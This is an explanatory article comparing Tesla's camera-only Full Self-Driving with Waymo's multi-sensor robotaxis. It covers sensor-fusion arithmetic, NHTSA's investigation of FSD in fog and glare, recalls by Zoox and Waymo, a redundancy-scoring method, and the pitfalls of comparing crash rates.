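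## Camera-only and multi-sensor vehicles on public roads

Cars on public roads encounter fog, smoke and floodwater, and the American companies Tesla and Waymo use different sensors to perceive them. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras. Waymo, which Google's parent company Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis that combine cameras, lidar and radar.

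The two systems also differ in how much they rely on a human driver. FSD is Level 2 on the industry's usual scale of automation, so a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. They drive without supervision under stated conditions, called the operational design domain, and must reach a safe state by themselves if something fails.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

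Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the explanation Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave at the time: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR." SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, so Musk was claiming that adding radar made the car's perception worse.

Adding a second sensor can make a car's estimates worse if the software combines the readings badly. Suppose a camera measures the sideways position of the car ahead with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in clear weather, and a radar measures it with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. If their errors are independent and the software gives both readings equal weight, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives 0.19 metres,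 only 5% better than the camera alone.

In fog that raises the camera's standard deviation to 2 metres, however, the same weighting method gives 0.57 metres, less than a third of the camera's own. A radar can therefore seem almost useless in average results, which mostly reflect clear weather, and still be very valuable in fog. The software can benefit from the radar only if it detects that the camera has become less reliable.

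A related argument is that conflicting sensors confuse the system. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article that AI software wrote from public information, paraphrases Musk as saying that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. Conflict is a real problem, but removing one of two sensors that disagree does not make the other accurate. If the remaining sensor is wrong, the car has lost its best sign of the error.

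Unnecessary braking is the most obvious harm a conflicting sensor could do, but Tesla's record gives little reason to blame radar for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated complaints that Teslas had suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. It identified no collisions. When NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, it noted that some of Tesla's data aligned with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* describes this as a rise in complaints after the switch. But complaints also rose after a 2021 recall, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

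The same article reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. Since the incidents continued for years after the switch, radar cannot have been the only cause. Tesla had also reduced them with software updates, so the effect of a software change could easily be mistaken for the effect of a sensor change.

Musk also argues, in the same quotation from Jalopnik, that "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets," so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to do the same. Human drivers show that light carries enough information for most driving, but not that it is enough in dense fog or low sun, when people also crash. Anyone who wants automated cars to be safer than human drivers also has a reason to give them information that people lack.

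### Waymo's case for several kinds of sensor

In August 2026 Waymo argued in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that cameras are necessary but not sufficient. It gave each kind of sensor a different main role. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and detects objects through rain, fog or dust that obscures the cameras. The redundancy is diverse because the sensors' functions overlap only in part.

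Waymo adds two protections besides its sensors. The first is a detailed stored map of the road. Fog does not affect the map, so it can help the car find its lane in poor visibility, but it cannot reveal a stalled lorry. The second is a separate AI program that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent but does not specify whether it makes its own estimate of the scene. If it relied on the main system's list of objects, it could approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that list.

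The 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that a car with several kinds of sensor can drive without supervision in many cities, but much weaker evidence that a camera-only car cannot, because they include none from a camera-only fleet for comparison.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, offers a more relevant comparison. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is essentially a lesion test, but the article gives no figures and does not establish whether Waymo put as much effort into the reduced versions as Tesla puts into its camera system. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo promotes would favour its own head start, and that advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

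### The investigation of Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, not as the lack of radar. The system, which Tesla introduced when it began to drop radar, is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The central issue is therefore whether FSD can detect its own perceptual errors in time.

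The investigation lists nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD warned late or not at all. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

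A driver who is warned late may not have enough room to stop. Suppose a car travels at 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour) and its driver needs 2 seconds to react. The car covers 58 metres before the brakes come on and, if it slows by 7 metres per second every second, another 60 metres before it stops, for a total of 118 metres. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a warning given when the obstacle appears is already too late, so the system has to react to the fog itself.

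The driver is also an imperfect backup for a camera, because glare and fog can impair both at once. Radar has a better chance of detecting a vehicle through fog, and a disagreement between the radar and the cameras could alert the system that the cameras had missed something. A camera-only system has to infer the problem from the degraded images.

Tesla's known response has been limited. It began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes if the cars had had it, so it probably would not have changed the other six. NHTSA also has concerns about the updated system. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Six additional incidents are under review.

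In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. Even eliminating the effects of glare completely would not solve the problem of fog or dust, which can block light before it reaches the camera.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In the fourth, NHTSA asked for messages, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had supplied earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The public letter does not reveal the document's findings.

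Several other requests could produce better evidence than the title does:

- NHTSA asked for any comparisons of performance across versions of the system, and for tests in reduced visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone.
- It asked how far each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.
- It asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.
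- It asked what Tesla had done to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes had led FSD to miss more real hazards.

NHTSA also asked Tesla to reconcile the system's abilities with the company's public claims. Musk, for example, had replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions."

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about false braking to 23 September. The answers may remain largely secret. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction. In early December 2026 the investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not published a finding on whether a defect exists.

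The nine crashes are strong evidence that FSD's warnings can fail in conditions that drivers commonly meet. They do not show how often this happens, because the count does not include the number of miles FSD drove in fog, glare or dust. To determine how many of the crashes a radar would have prevented, engineers would have to reconstruct each scene, establish what a particular radar would have detected, and test whether the software would have acted on it.

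### Recalls of vehicles with several kinds of sensor

Zoox, another robotaxi company, uses several kinds of sensor. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty vehicles drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote operator guided it backwards. In July, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles. It found no injuries and no other such events.

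In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox left the field for the cause blank. It fixed the problem with a software update that improved an existing ability to detect smoke, so the sensors probably supplied some useful data. But thick smoke can block both cameras and lidar, and the report does not establish what the car could detect behind it.

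Waymo's flood recall contains clearer evidence. On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that a creek in San Antonio swept the taxi away and crews recovered it four days later. Crews had also rescued another empty Waymo from high water in the city on 4 April.

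The taxi's sensors had therefore detected the water, but they may not have been able to measure its depth. Cameras, lidar and radar can all detect a flooded surface without measuring how far below it the road is. If a detailed map showed that the road's lowest point was 0.9 metres below the water's edge, the software could infer a maximum depth of about 0.9 metres without a depth sensor. This would be a form of analytical redundancy, but it would fail if the flood had washed away the road.

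The table shows how well the two recall reports support each possible explanation.

| Possible failure | Zoox in smoke | Waymo in floodwater |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors lacked information | Possible, because smoke can block light | Unlikely for the presence of water, but possible for its depth |
| The software misinterpreted the data | Likely, because it may not detect heavy smoke | Possible, if it underestimated the danger |
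| The software chose the wrong action | Possible, because the car entered before it braked | Likely, because it slowed but did not stop |
| The company let the car drive in unsuitable conditions | Possible, because Zoox's interim remedy was to strengthen measures that keep cars away from fires | Likely, because Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict service where floods were likely |

Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo restricted their operation on the day of the incident through weather-related controls and map changes, but was still developing a final remedy in May. A spare sensor in each car would not have helped if the software had still kept the car driving.

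Two other Waymo recalls involve failures after sensing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes taxis that stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. They had recognised a reason to stop but did not wait long enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its vehicles drove at speed into motorway construction zones because they were giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize" the zone. That wording leaves open whether the error was in interpreting the scene or in deciding what to do.

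These cases show that having several kinds of sensor does not guarantee safe driving. The extra sensors may still help, but recalls list only failures, so they leave out cases such as a radar detecting a car that fog has hidden from the cameras.

### Judging redundancy by the conditions it covers

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that designers of Level 4 vehicles should judge redundancy by the abilities it preserves and the failure conditions it covers, rather than by the number of sensors. Waymo's taxi would score highly on a sensor count even if none of its sensors could measure the depth of a flood. Their method checks whether the remaining parts perform well enough for each combination of surroundings, fault and required ability.

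The method gives each sensor a score *q* from 0 to 1 for a particular ability in particular conditions. It combines the scores as

$$\varphi = 1 - \prod_e (1-q_e)$$

so every extra sensor raises the total, but by less when the total is already high. The following scores, for measuring the relative speed of another object, are assumptions and not measurements.

| Sensor | Clear day | Fog |
|---|---|---|
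| Camera | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Lidar | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Radar | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In fog, a car with one camera, one lidar and one radar scores 1 − 0.82 × 0.67 × 0.10, or about 0.95. If the radar fails, the score falls to 0.45. On a clear day, the score after the same failure would be 0.73, so the camera and lidar back up the radar much better then than in fog. In the full model, which has eight sensors and accounts for where they point, the worst gap was also in measuring the speed of objects ahead when the radars failed in fog.

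However, the formula can give a high score to a car that has many sensors of the same kind. By the same calculation, a car with ten cameras, one lidar and no radar would score 0.91 in fog, nearly as high as the car with a working radar, even though fog would degrade all ten cameras at once, as darkness would. Ferreira and Fallahi acknowledge that their rule does not account for this shared degradation and that engineers have to model it separately.

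How much redundancy a vehicle needs also depends on what it must do after a failure. In the model, removing sensors one at a time caused 292 additional gaps in coverage if the vehicle had to keep driving after a sensor fault, and 73 if it only had to make a safe stop. Even then, the rear camera was the only one of the 18 components that a designer could remove without moving or combining others. All the inputs were artificial, so these results illustrate the method but do not show which parts a real car can do without.

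The same reasoning applies to Tesla's driver. A car with a person as the backup may need fewer sensors to continue after a failure than a Level 4 car, which has to provide the backup itself. But the person needs a reliable warning and enough time to respond.

Waymo's latest hardware shows why the number of sensors is a poor measure of robustness. The sixth-generation system has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth, but they have higher resolution and built-in cleaning. Lidar and radar compensate when a camera's view is limited, and microphones can detect a siren before the emergency vehicle is in view. The newer system could therefore handle more conditions with fewer cameras, but Waymo has not published tests that would show how large the improvement is.

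### What crash rates can and cannot show

Waymo says its taxis are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Tesla executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one with a human driver. The two figures cannot be used to rank the companies' sensors, because they count different crashes under different conditions.

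US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla's calculations in a June 2026 letter that draws on a Reuters investigation. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla compared crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. If three crashes require towing for every one that sets off an airbag, a fleet of average safety would appear three times as safe as it is.

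The senators also objected that Tesla compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a hazard and the driver takes control ten seconds before the impact, Tesla does not count the crash. But a longer window can include crashes that drivers caused after they took control.

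Comparing FSD directly with Waymo adds further problems.

| Difference | FSD | Waymo | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A driver should prevent mistakes from becoming crashes | Nobody in the car has to supervise | FSD's rate measures the system and driver together |
| Roads | Drivers use it on a wide range of roads | The taxis serve selected areas | Some roads have more crashes per mile than others |
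| Weather | Drivers can use it in poor visibility | Waymo can suspend service in bad weather | Avoiding bad weather can lower the crash rate without improving perception |
| Reporting | Damage or a lost connection can keep crash data from reaching Tesla | Waymo owns and monitors its taxis | Missing crashes can make a system look safer |

NHTSA's crash reports lack the data needed to correct for these differences. As Senator Markey's office notes, the agency does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the reports give the number of crashes but not the rate.

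Even a fair comparison of crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo's taxis also differ from Teslas in their maps, driving software, path checks and service restrictions. A better test would run both sensor arrangements on the same vehicle and routes, with the camera-only software trained specifically to drive without the other sensors. Engineers could start with recorded drives and then use closed-loop simulation. They would also have to report results for fog, smoke and glare separately.

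Austin may eventually offer a better comparison. Waymo already operates there, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service there on 3 September 2026. These vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so the results would no longer depend on a driver who can take the wheel. The companies could also compare trips on the same streets in the same weather.

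Useful results would still take a lot of driving. Suppose one fleet has two injury crashes per million miles and the other has one. Each would have to drive about 25 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level. If one mile in a hundred were foggy and each fleet's crash rate were the same in fog as overall, each would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles in total for the same chance of detecting the difference in fog alone.
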